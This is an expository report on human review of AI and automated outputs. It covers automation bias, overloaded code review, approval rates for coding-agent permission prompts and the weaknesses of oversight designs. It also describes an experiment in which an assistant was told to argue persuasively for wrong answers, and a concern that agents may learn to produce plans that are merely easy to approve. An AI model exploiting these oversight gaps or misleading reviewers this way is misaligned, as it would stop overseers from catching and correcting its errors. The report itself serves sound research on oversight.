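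Attempts to reduce the effect have had mixed results. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let people correct their previous answer, and most of the extra misses disappeared, which suggested that people had been pressing "no" out of habit. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that people still missed many rare targets in more difficult images, even when they could correct themselves. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) had more success with short bursts of practice in which targets were common and people learned at once whether they were right. For a while afterwards, people missed fewer rare targets.

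An office could copy this by starting the day with 20 old files, half of them containing an error, and giving the answer after each. The reviewer would probably raise more false alarms afterwards, so the practice makes most sense where a missed error costs far more than an unnecessary query. (Seeded errors, which are known errors placed among real cases, can also be used to measure the catch rate.)

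### Ignoring alarms and trusting silence

Reviewers can miss problems by dismissing the system's warnings or by not checking cases it didn't flag. Reducing false alarms may stop reviewers from dismissing warnings, but it doesn't get them to check unflagged cases. If the system also misses more problems, skipping those cases may do more harm.

Trusting the system when it raises no alarm is often sensible. In the example, the system leaves 8,920 cases unflagged, and only 10 of them have the problem. Checking them all at five minutes each would take 743 hours. But reviewers who don't check these cases may not notice when the system gets worse. If its sensitivity fell from 90% to 50%, missed problems would rise from 10 to 50, but alarms would fall only from 1,080 to 1,040.

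Programmers trust a coding agent's work when it appears to run without errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 participants an agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code that visibly failed, and sometimes code that passed the available checks despite a defect. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the hidden ones while feeling confident, and some ran general checks that could not have revealed the defect. In earlier interviews, one user said they read little of an agent's work "unless it is not working".

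Agents often give no warning when they go wrong. An agent or tool flagged a deviation in only 31% of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined. A reviewer who opened only flagged runs would have missed more than two-thirds of these failures.

### More work than people can read

Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which a colleague can review before it becomes part of the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told staff to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025.

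Because the number of contributors also grew, the company's total rose to 3.1 times its earlier level. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the load on each roughly doubled. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from about 39%.

| For every 100 pull requests before the mandate | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
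| Total | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | about 210 |
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | about 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | about 100 |

*Calculated from the reported shares and overall growth.*

Reviewers did more reviews than before, including more with comments, but the work grew faster than they could read it. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the study, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Automated review rose from about 19% of pull requests to 84%. Part of the fall in human review also came from a company policy, introduced late in the study, that let some changes through on automatic approval.

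The company did not reverse a larger share of its changes, and He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It is weak evidence of how well the reviewers did, because an undiscovered security hole doesn't lead to a reversal and the company may have used AI for safer changes. The company also adopted AI enthusiastically and set no limit on AI spending, so other firms may see smaller increases in volume.

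The pattern is less uniform in open-source projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the public code of 224 organisations. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those that did. Weighting the results by contributor removes this gap. Among contributors classed as "fleet operators", the review rate fell below 30%, but it was only about 50% in early 2024, before the analysis could detect any AI use. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests written by people working with AI closed without any explicit review.

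The AI-written changes that people review seem to get at least as much attention as human-written ones. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8% more rounds when the code came from AI. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of rounds did not change, but AI-written pull requests received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer from first review to completion. High volume therefore seems to lead people to skip some changes or approve them with little scrutiny, while still examining others closely.

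### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

Coding agents can also ask for permission before running a command or changing a file. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that such designs gradually make people worse at oversight. Users have to pursue their own goal while judging each request, and the agent produces more text than they can follow. They get used to approving, and as they do less of the work themselves, they lose the skill needed to judge it. If developers then treat approvals as a sign of success when training the next agent, it may learn to produce plans that are easy to approve, which would weaken scrutiny further.

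This position paper reports no new experiment, but data from Anthropic on its coding agent, Claude Code, allow a partial test. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026). That figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because if 999 commands in 1,000 were safe, a perfectly careful user would approve 99.9%.

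In a more informative experiment, 1,053 paid testers each saw one prompt with a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session, and only 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Mitchell and colleagues would predict this decline. But even early in the session, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, so fatigue from earlier prompts cannot explain most of the misses. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the command's position was random. If it was not, the testers who saw it late may have clicked through prompts quickly from the start. All the testers were working in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful than they would be at work.

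Anthropic was arguing for replacing these prompts with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six commands that the check allowed, so requiring their approval as well would have raised the catch rate by less than one percentage point. Anthropic doesn't report a false-alarm rate for the testers or the check in this experiment. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

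Other figures fit the argument less well. Claude Code's users reject 39% of its plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some users probably reject a plan because they have changed their minds, but people evidently still make choices when asked about something they care about and can judge.

Experienced users also intervene more often. An Anthropic study reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users interrupted the agent in 5% of turns and more experienced users in about 9%. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and this share rises with experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. As they gain experience, users seem to move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The higher interruption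 rate suggests that experience doesn't simply make users passive, though the agent may do more in each turn for experienced users, and an interruption need not mean that the user caught an error.

Evidence from medicine also suggests that people disregard prompts more because they receive too many than because they gradually tire of them. Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that clinicians were less likely to accept alerts when they received more per patient and when more of those were repeats, but that responses to a newly introduced alert did not decline over time.

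Mitchell and colleagues' criticism of designs that ask for approval too often is therefore well supported. Their broader claim, that overseeing agents makes people worse at it, is plausible but unproven. Testing it would require giving the same people comparable errors to catch before and after months of this work. Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by noting that authorising a chain of actions is harder than judging a search result. That explains why people might oversee agents badly from the start, but not why they would get worse.

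### Choosing what to send

The right amount of review depends partly on how well the system's own signals separate its mistakes from its correct answers. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether a patient's kidneys had been injured after a scan. The systems stated their confidence in each answer, and a person would review any answer below a threshold. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

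share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers + share reviewed × reviewer's success rate

GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To reach a target of 76% reliability, people would have to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's answers but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, because Sonnet 5's confidence was more useful for finding its mistakes. The procedure aimed for 81% on the cases used to set the threshold, to leave a margin for error. If the answers to review were chosen at random, people would have to review about 48% for either system to reach that level.

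These shares depend on the assumption that reviewers correctly decide 90% of the cases they see, which Chatrath and colleagues did not measure. If the true figure were 80%, reliability would fall by about four percentage points for GPT-5.4 and three for Sonnet 5. Cases where a system's confidence is low may also be harder for people. No amount of review could raise reliability above 90% in this study, because the reviewers were assumed to be no more accurate than that.

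An organisation that cannot review everything properly can raise the threshold for an alarm. Suppose that in the 10,000-case example this lowers sensitivity to 75% and raises specificity to 98%. The reviewer then gets 273 alarms instead of 1,080, and 27% are real instead of 8%. At five minutes per alarm, review time falls from 90 hours to 23. But 25 problem cases now go unflagged instead of 10. A reviewer who acted on 60% of the real alarms before would have to act on at least 72% now to catch as many problems.

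Reducing false alarms by other means can also let more real problems through. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that a second, more careful automatic check reduced false alarms from 8.5% of harmless actions to 0.4%, but raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. The test included only 52 dangerous actions.

Ranking cases by risk avoids a fixed threshold. The reviewer starts with the riskiest case and works down the list until time runs out, so more cases go unchecked in a busy week. Cases near the top are also more likely to have a problem, which should reduce the misses that occur when reviewers rarely see one. The mistakes left unchecked are in cases the system scored as low risk, including any with a new kind of problem it doesn't recognise. Before relying on the scores, the organisation should check that they match how often the problem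 occurs. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* recommends doing this before setting a threshold.

The answers used for that check also need to be right. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026) tested a model that looked for details in police crash reports, such as whether an animal was involved. When the model was judged against incomplete database entries, people had to review almost every flagged report to make 90% of the flags correct for eight of the nine kinds of detail. All nine needed less review when the model was judged against people's reading of the reports. An organisation with poor records could easily have people check more than necessary.

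A random sample of unflagged cases can reveal problems that thresholds and rankings miss. Nearly all unflagged cases would still go unchecked, so the sample is mainly useful for detecting a change in the system. With the higher threshold, a weekly sample of 200 would usually contain no problem cases, but ten weeks of samples would contain about 5 on average, or about 15 if the system's sensitivity had fallen from 75% to 25%. Checking 200 cases takes 17 hours, so checking both the sample and the 273 alarms would still take less than half the original 90 hours.

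Batching means letting an agent finish a sensible unit of work and then reviewing all of it together. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this because a person can judge related actions better when they see them side by side. Batching also replaces many small requests with one that may deserve thought. However, the reviewer sees the actions only after the agent has taken them, and may skim a large batch. The agent should therefore still stop for review before deleting data, sending money or doing anything else irreversible.

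The remaining option is to limit the system to the number of cases the reviewer can check. If a reviewer has six hours a day and a proper check takes ten minutes, the system should send no more than 36 cases a day. At 72, the reviewer would have to halve the time for each or leave half unread. Limiting the flow lets someone check every case, but it does not make rare errors easier to see, and cases have to wait. Waiting is often the better choice for software changes, but for a benefit claim or a suspected stroke, the delay can do more harm than the errors the review would catch. The organisation then needs more reviewers or a narrower review.

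## Showing the output so that people check it

Reviewers who have enough time for every case can still accept the system's answer without checking it. An organisation can try to prevent this by changing when the answer appears, what appears beside it, what reviewers practise beforehand, what they have at stake, or what they find out afterwards. Most of these measures worked in one experiment and failed in another, so it matters what each one depends on.

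### Judging before seeing the answer

People who see the system's answer first may look only for reasons to accept it. If they have to decide before seeing it, they must at least look at the evidence, and a conflicting answer then gives them a reason to look again.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this online with 199 people, who looked at photographs of meals and picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from a list of about ten. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation at once. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think: they made a decision before seeing the suggestion and could then revise it, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it.

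| Right ingredient chosen | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Designs that made people think |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Meals the AI got right | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |

*The last row is calculated from the other two.*

On the meals the AI got wrong, the three designs more than tripled the share of right answers, but people using them still did much worse on those meals than people who had no AI. Their overall accuracy was no better than with the plain display, apparently because they also rejected more of the AI's correct suggestions.

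The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that judging first works better than the other two. A 30-second wait may work just as well. People also gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, and reviewers who dislike judging first may enter a careless answer just to get past that step.

A trial with medical staff gave a less encouraging result. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had 48 physicians and final-year medical students (more than a third were students) classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half of them saw the AI's answer before listening. The other half listened and answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. All had read that the AI was 96% accurate, but the researchers lowered its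 accuracy from 90% in the first ten recordings to 60%, 50% and finally 0%.

Accuracy across both groups fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, the physicians who judged first got 52% right and the others got 65%. With 24 people in each group, this gap could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published spread of scores, runs from about 2 points in favour of judging first to 27 points against it. The trial is therefore better evidence that judging first did not help than that it did harm.

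The physicians who judged first were right more often before they saw the AI's answer than after. Their first answers stayed about as accurate throughout, but their confidence in those answers fell, and did so sooner than their trust in the AI. In the last block the AI was always wrong, so it contradicted every correct first answer. Only six of the 48 physicians reported afterwards, without prompting, that the AI had become less reliable. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the physicians doubted themselves because of the 96% figure.

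In the last block, the researchers introduced a second fault by pairing each sound with a picture from a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong. This makes it impossible to tell how much of the result came from the AI's answers. A real AI is also unlikely to be wrong every time on a question with two answers, because anyone who noticed could reverse its recommendations.

A person who judges a case before seeing the system's answer forms an independent opinion, but can then abandon it. An organisation could instead keep the person's first answer and send any disagreement with the system to a second reviewer. Suppose that, in 1,000 cases with two possible answers, the system gets 50 wrong, the first reviewer gets 100 wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will both be wrong in about 5 cases and disagree in 140. If the second reviewer settles 90% of the disagreements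 correctly, 14 will end up wrong. Adding the 5 shared errors gives 19, compared with 50 for the system alone.

This figure is optimistic, because people and AI models tend to find some of the same cases hard, as Shi's experiments on overseeing AI showed. The arrangement also saves no time, since someone has to decide every case from scratch. It suits decisions where an error would be very serious, or a small sample of routine decisions.

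### Explanations and evidence

Explanations are meant to show reviewers where a system went wrong. Expert systems already provided them for this reason, but MYCIN could display a sound rule and still be wrong because another rule was missing.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) tested explanations on three tasks, using an AI about as accurate as the participants. People and AI together did better than either alone, but explanations did not add to the improvement. They made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

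It isn't necessarily bad if reviewers accept more outputs, both right and wrong. In the example with a 5% error rate, the reviewer corrected 20 of 1,000 cases and made 19 others wrong. If explanations reduced the catch rate from 40% to 30% and the false-override rate from 2% to 1%, the reviewer would correct 15 cases and make about 10 wrong, leaving about 45 errors instead of 49. But the reviewer would also miss five more of the system's errors, which would be worse overall if those errors could injure someone.

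Explanations can do better when they make checking easier. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the effort of agreeing. In five studies, 731 participants solved mazes with a simulated AI. Their over-reliance on it depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to follow and how much money was at stake. Explanations could reduce over-reliance when working out the answer was hard but checking the explanation was easy.

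The equivalent in an office is a program that reports that a contract allows early termination and links to the clause. Reading the clause takes a minute, while finding it might take an hour. A paragraph explaining why the contract probably allows termination doesn't save the reviewer that search, because they would still have to find the clause to check the explanation. But a reviewer who reads only the linked clause won't notice if the program missed another clause that cancels it.

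Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested the effect of showing people an AI's evidence separately from the effect of showing its verdict. People recruited online judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. Nine groups each saw a different selection of output from a fact-checking AI that searched the web, and a tenth worked unaided. The researchers concentrated on 280 sentences where the fact-checking AI had low confidence and was right only about 60% of the time.

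Only one selection of the AI's output helped people when the AI was right without detectably harming their accuracy when it was wrong. It showed the search results and the quotations the AI picked out, but no reasoning or verdict. People who saw it were right on 79% of the sentences the AI judged correctly, compared with 71% for unaided people. On the sentences the AI got wrong, they scored 64% and unaided people scored 62%, a difference that could be due to chance.

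People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict scored up to 86% when the AI was right, but significantly worse than people with no help when it was wrong. This fits Vasconcelos's account. Quotations make a sentence quicker to check, and without a verdict people can't simply agree with the AI instead of checking.

In a later round, after the pool of participants had had more practice, the quotations no longer helped, perhaps because people had become good at finding evidence themselves. Unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75% to 83%. The full display, with verdict and confidence, made people less accurate. A display that helps new staff may therefore need changing after a few months.

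Letting reviewers question the AI about its answer gives it more chances to persuade them. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave students reasoning questions. They then took the correct answer each student was most confident in and had an assistant argue for a wrong answer to the same question. After a conversation of up to five minutes, 42% of students gave up their correct answer, compared with 17% of those who saw only a one-line message stating the wrong answer.

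The researchers had told the assistant to be as persuasive as possible and let it make things up, so an ordinary assistant might mislead fewer people. Still, the students had been 95% confident on average. A reviewer who asks a chatbot to justify its own output may get a more persuasive argument for a wrong answer.

One remedy is to show arguments for both sides. In the first of two studies in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 people questioned a language model about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Half of them first read the model's arguments for each of the two possible answers. This group was more accurate than the others when the model was wrong, which is promising, but the researchers had not planned this comparison. Overall accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without, both below the 75% that people would have scored by always accepting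 the model's answer.

Other versions of the idea have worked less well. In Jain's experiment, people who saw an argument for each verdict did no better than unaided people, whether the AI was right or wrong. Xu and colleagues showed people a model's two most likely answers. This clearly helped only on items where the model's top answer was right.

### Showing how confident the system is

If a reviewer knows only that a system is right 90% of the time, they can't tell which outputs to doubt. A confidence figure for each output could direct their attention to the ones most likely to be wrong.

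The best evidence for this comes from a study of aircraft icing, the same problem as in Sarter and Schroeder's experiment. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 simulated approaches with an aid that diagnosed icing. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the others saw continual updates of its confidence. Pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer stalls and were more likely to reverse their first response when that response was not working. They also estimated the aid's accuracy better.

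The pilots were professionals, and the researchers measured stalls rather than opinions about the display. But the pilots could also feel and see how the aircraft responded, and the confidence display may have helped mostly by preparing them to take those signs seriously. Someone deciding a benefit claim gets no such feedback from the file.

Confidence figures have been less helpful to people working at a screen. One version of the meals experiment showed the AI's confidence whenever it was low, and Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between this and the plain explanation. In the fact-checking experiment, people who saw the AI's verdict and its confidence did significantly worse than unaided people on the sentences the AI got wrong. The AI's confidence was 62% or less for every sentence in that comparison, so showing people that an answer was uncertain did not stop them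 from relying on it.

The figure also has to be lower when the system is wrong, and an organisation can check this on past cases. If it isn't lower, displaying it can only make the wrong answers more convincing.

The AI's confidence may be more useful for choosing which cases people review than as a number shown to them. Jain and colleagues accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and used human judgements for the rest. Accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences rose from 87.7% with the AI alone to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when people had the quotations. The 91.3% figure is a reasonably fair test of the quotations, because people were judging exactly the sentences where the AI was weakest. However, each human answer was the majority view of several people, so using a single reviewer per case would improve accuracy less.

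### Making reviewers answerable

People who expect to justify a decision have a reason to check it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, tested this with 181 participants doing a simulated flight task with an aid that was sometimes wrong. Participants who were accountable for their accuracy or their overall performance made fewer omission and commission errors. Making participants accountable for speed did not reduce these errors.

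A benefits office that counts each officer's cases per day holds its staff accountable for speed, even if its policy requires careful review. It could also measure accuracy, but only if someone else determines the right answer for at least some cases. Otherwise an officer can justify an approval by pointing out that the program recommended it.

In the 1998 simulator experiment, telling airline pilots that they were accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt personally accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to say they feel accountable. Airline pilots are also already accountable for their flying every day, so an instruction in an experiment may add little. The same instruction could have more effect on office staff whose work nobody had examined before.

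Paying people to check carefully has also had mixed results. Higher rewards reduced over-reliance in the maze experiments, where careful participants could find out whether the AI was right. In Recchia's first study, half of the participants knew they could earn a £6 bonus for questioning the model well, but this had no significant effect on their accuracy. That may be because the bonus was small and hard to win, but we would also expect this result if the participants were already trying and couldn't tell good answers from bad ones. Holding reviewers to account for errors they can't detect is likely to make them anxious, and it may lead them to follow the system to protect themselves, as some bail judges appear to do.

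### Warnings, second reviewers and practice with failures

Telling reviewers that the system makes mistakes is the easiest measure and one of the least effective. In *Aircrews and Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (2001) trained professional pilots about automation bias and displayed prompts to verify what the automation reported, but neither had an effect. Similar training led students to follow fewer wrong instructions from an automated aid, but they missed just as many events that the aid failed to announce.

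More recent experiments routinely included warnings, but people were still misled. The fact-checkers read in several places that the AI's summary and evidence could be misleading. The students in Jones and colleagues' experiments read that the advisor might not always be correct and that they should think critically. None of these experiments had a group without warnings, so the warnings may have helped, but most of the problem remained. A general warning applies equally to every output, so it gives the reviewer no reason to doubt a particular one.

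Adding a second crew member did not help either. Professional crews were as prone to automation bias as pilots flying alone, and the same had been found earlier for two-person student crews. Two people looking at the same screen can easily make the same mistake, and each may assume that the other has checked.

By contrast, combining the judgments of people who work separately can improve accuracy a lot. When Jain's fact-checkers judged the full set of sentences unaided, individuals were right 75% of the time, while the majority view of the five or six people who judged each sentence was right 81% of the time. On the 280 hard sentences, with quotations to help, the figures were 75% and 85%. Few offices can afford five reviewers per case, but having two people decide separately, with a third for disagreements, would achieve some of this gain at lower cost.

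Letting people experience an aid's failures is a more promising form of training. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), using the spacecraft simulation described earlier. During training, some of the 24 participants received wrong diagnoses from the aid, while the others were only told that such failures could happen. Those who had experienced failures later opened more of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, but still too few.

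The experiment was small, and more checking does not guarantee fewer mistakes. Other work by Manzey's group showed that people can open every reading and still accept a wrong diagnosis. But the comparison is useful because both groups knew that the aid could fail, and only one had seen it happen.

A benefits office could copy this by adapting the practice with old files described earlier, showing new reviewers the program's decision on each claim before they learn the right answer. The wrong decisions among these should include the kinds of error the program actually makes. A reviewer who has practised only on arithmetic mistakes may learn to check the arithmetic but still miss the letter that the program ignored.

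People probably need to be shown the correct answer to notice a system's errors. The physicians in the heart-sound trial saw many failures, including ten in a row at the end, but nobody pointed them out. Even when the researchers asked whether the system had changed, only 18 of the 48 physicians reported that it had become less reliable.

### Telling reviewers what the right answer was

Feedback lets people compare the system's answer with the truth, and so learn how far to rely on it. Jones and colleagues tested how much difference this makes by having students discuss four questions with an assistant that was either right on all of them or wrong on all of them. Only some students learned the correct answer after each conversation. The assistant then argued for a wrong answer to a fifth question, the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence.

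| Students persuaded to give up a correct answer | Assistant right on the first four | Assistant wrong on the first four |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, the assistant's record strongly affected whether students followed it. Without feedback, students were at least as likely to follow an assistant that had always been wrong as one that had always been right, and the 10-point gap in the second row could be chance. In an earlier experiment without feedback, which used questions students were unsure about, the assistant persuaded them about 90% of the time regardless of its record. Those students rated the always-wrong assistant as wrong more often than the always-right one, so they had some idea of the difference but did not act on it.

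The first column of the table shows a risk in reviewing a good system. Students who had learned that the assistant was right four times out of four followed it to a wrong answer in 67% of cases, compared with 38% for those who had received no feedback. They had learned from feedback how reliable the assistant was in general, which made them more likely to accept its mistake. Complacency develops in a similar way, except that here the reviewer's trust rests on accurate information.

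Most systems that an organisation keeps using are right most of the time, so ordinary feedback will mainly confirm that they can be trusted. If a system is right 95% of the time, a reviewer who learns the true answer to 20 randomly chosen cases has a 36% chance of seeing no mistakes. Feedback sessions should therefore include more failures than a random sample would, and show how the reviewer could have spotted each one. Reviewers should also know how common such failures really are, or they may start overturning correct outputs.

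The experiment in the table used four conversations with a psychology student, which is very different from months of work with the same program. The assistant was also either always right or always wrong before the last question, which made its record unusually easy to learn. Real feedback can be slow or one-sided. For example, an office hears from people whose claims it wrongly refused, but people it wrongly paid have little reason to complain, so its officers may come to believe that the program errs only by being too harsh.

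Reviewers can't reliably make up for the missing feedback by doing their own research. In Recchia and colleagues' second study, 106 freelancers each answered 48 difficult questions. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, then spent about 20 minutes searching the web without AI tools. After searching, they were more confident in the AI's answers than before, even when those answers were wrong. This also happened in a later group that earned $15 for each correct answer.

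Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. Someone who finds support for one claim in the AI's answer may think the conclusion is supported too. That seems likely, but misleading sources could have the same effect, since when an AI gets a question wrong, the pages that are easiest to find may also support the wrong answer. People did at least move towards the AI's answer less when it was wrong than when it was right.

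Despite all that research, the freelancers were right on only 73–74% of the questions, about the same as if they had accepted every answer from the AI. Half of them also had a list of AI-written questions to guide their search, but the list did not improve accuracy, and experts thought only about 40% of its suggestions were likely to help. A separate group of ten people who searched without seeing the AI's answer averaged 73%. Two of the ten scored higher than all 106 people who had seen it, and two others scored lower than nearly all of them. Ten people are too few to show much about the average effect of seeing the AI's answer, but their results suggest that who does the research can matter more than the instructions they get.

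### Which measures have the best evidence

The ranking below is a judgement about the evidence for each method, not an order in which to try them. It gives most weight to large, replicated experiments that counted errors. Practice with known failures ranks fairly low because only one small experiment supports it, but it takes an afternoon and would be a sensible place to start. Separate judgements have better evidence but can double the cost of a review.

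| Rank | Measure | Why it ranks here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt feedback on the right answer | Large effect on whom people trusted, repeated with 420 students assigned at random; may increase trust in a good system's rare mistakes |
| 2 | Evidence that is quick to check, shown without a verdict | Support from two research groups; the benefit disappeared once people were practised |
| 3 | Several people judging separately | Clear gains in accuracy in two rounds of one project, with five or more people per item |
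| 4 | Confidence for each case | Fewer stalls among 30 professional pilots; no benefit in two online experiments |
| 5 | Being answerable for accuracy | Fewer errors among 181 participants; no significant effect on airline pilots |
| 6 | Practice with real failures | More checking among 24 participants; no good evidence yet of fewer errors |
| 7 | Judging first | Some benefit when pooled with two other designs; none among 48 physicians |
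| 8 | General warnings, or a second person at the same screen | Little or no effect on professional pilots |
| 9 | Explanations that argue for the system's answer | People accept more wrong answers as well as more right ones |

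## Testing whether the review works and keeping it working

An organisation has to test its own review repeatedly, because a display that helped fact-checkers may not help benefits officers, and reviewers who were careful in their first month may be approving everything by the end of the year. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 research seminar, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues conclude that oversight becomes effective only through repeated evaluation. The measures they list include how often people detect and override wrong outputs.

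### The measurement procedure

For each case, the organisation needs to know what the system answered, what the reviewer finally decided and what the right answer was. Some software overwrites the system's answer when a reviewer changes it, so someone should check that it keeps both. The procedure then has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of recent cases, including those the system didn't flag and those the reviewer approved without comment.
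2. Have someone establish the right answer for each case without seeing the system's answer or the reviewer's decision. If the cases are difficult, two people should do this separately, with a third to settle disagreements.
3. Calculate the catch rate from the outputs that were wrong and the false-override rate from those that were right.
4. Compare the errors left after review with those that the system alone and staff alone would have made.
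5. Repeat the test at fixed intervals, and after any change to the software, the caseload or the team.

The fourth step needs an experiment, because nobody can tell afterwards what a reviewer would have decided without seeing the output. Suppose a benefits office randomly splits 4,000 claims into two groups of 2,000. Officers review the program's decisions on one group and decide the claims in the other without seeing the program's decisions.

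| | Wrong decisions per 2,000 claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 100 | 5% |
| Officers alone | 140 | 7% |
| Officers reviewing the program | 80 | 4% |

The reviewing officers changed 70 decisions, correcting 45 and introducing errors in 25. They corrected 45% of the wrong decisions and wrongly changed 1.3% of the right ones. If each change had been equally likely to correct a decision or introduce an error, a gap this large would occur only about 2% of the time, so the review probably helps.

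*Keeping an Eye on AI* describes three increasingly demanding standards for effective oversight: people can take over when the system fails, they can detect its errors, and people and the system together do better than either alone. This office meets the third. A power station that keeps an operator as a backup might need only the first, and would test it by switching the system off in a drill.

An office that can't establish the right answer for all 2,000 decisions can still find out whether review reduced the number of errors by checking only the 70 that officers changed, since the other 1,930 are the same with or without review. This doesn't give the catch rate, because the 55 errors that officers missed are all among the decisions they approved.

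People sometimes disagree about the right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses a program that selects job applicants for interview. Its developer counts a selection as unfair if one group's success rate is below 80% of the best-performing group's. If the program invites three of ten women and four of ten men, the ratio is 75%, so the selection fails the developer's test. But the employer may still judge it fair, and European discrimination law has relied more on context than on such thresholds. Whether a reviewer who accepts the selection has missed an error therefore depends on the standard used. An organisation should settle its standard before testing the review, and should separately report cases on which its own experts disagree.

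### Why the override rate proves nothing by itself

Organisations often know how many outputs their reviewers change, because the software counts this automatically, but the count doesn't show whether reviewers changed the right ones. Suppose a system gets 50 of 1,000 outputs wrong and reviewers change 50, an override rate of 5%. If they correct the 50 wrong outputs, no errors remain. If they choose 50 at random, they fix two or three errors and spoil the other outputs they change, leaving about 95 errors.

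A change in the override rate is just as ambiguous. If it falls from 5% to 2%, the system may have improved, the cases may have become easier, or the reviewers may have stopped checking. A minimum override rate would make matters worse, because a reviewer who was short of the target could meet it by changing a few correct decisions.

### Seeded errors and airport security

An organisation may wait a long time for natural errors to test its review. The problem is extreme at airports, where hardly any screener will ever see a bomb in a passenger's bag. For more than two decades, many airports have used threat image projection, which inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag during ordinary work. If the screener reports a threat, they see a message that the picture was artificial and then inspect the bag without it. If they clear the bag, they see a message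 that they missed the threat.

The same method works for reviewers, although they start from a system's answer and screeners usually search the image themselves. An office can put a known wrong decision in the queue, record whether the reviewer corrects it, and then tell them the answer straight away. The seeded error must not do any harm, so a hospital could attach a wrong dose to an invented patient and have the software cancel the order as soon as the pharmacist has decided. The office should tell reviewers that it uses seeded errors, but not which cases contain them. Otherwise, the first one they discover will look like a trap.

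The results measure how often reviewers catch the errors that someone chose to plant. If screeners see the same few pictures repeatedly, they may learn to recognise those pictures without getting better at finding weapons. Reviewers can also identify a planted benefit decision from unrelated clues, such as a reference number that is out of sequence.

Seeded errors will be too easy if they are drawn only from errors that reviewers caught in the past. Suppose a program makes 60 obvious errors and 40 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. They catch 58 of the 100 errors, and 54 of those 58 are obvious. A test built from those 58 would show a catch rate of about 84%, although the true rate is 58%. The office should also include errors that came to light through appeals, complaints and independent audits.

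Seeding errors also changes the catch rate it is meant to measure. At a 1% error rate, planting one error in every hundred cases doubles the number that reviewers see. People miss fewer targets when targets are more common, so seeding probably makes reviewers better at finding real errors too. An office therefore can't seed errors for a month, stop, and assume that the catch rate will stay the same.

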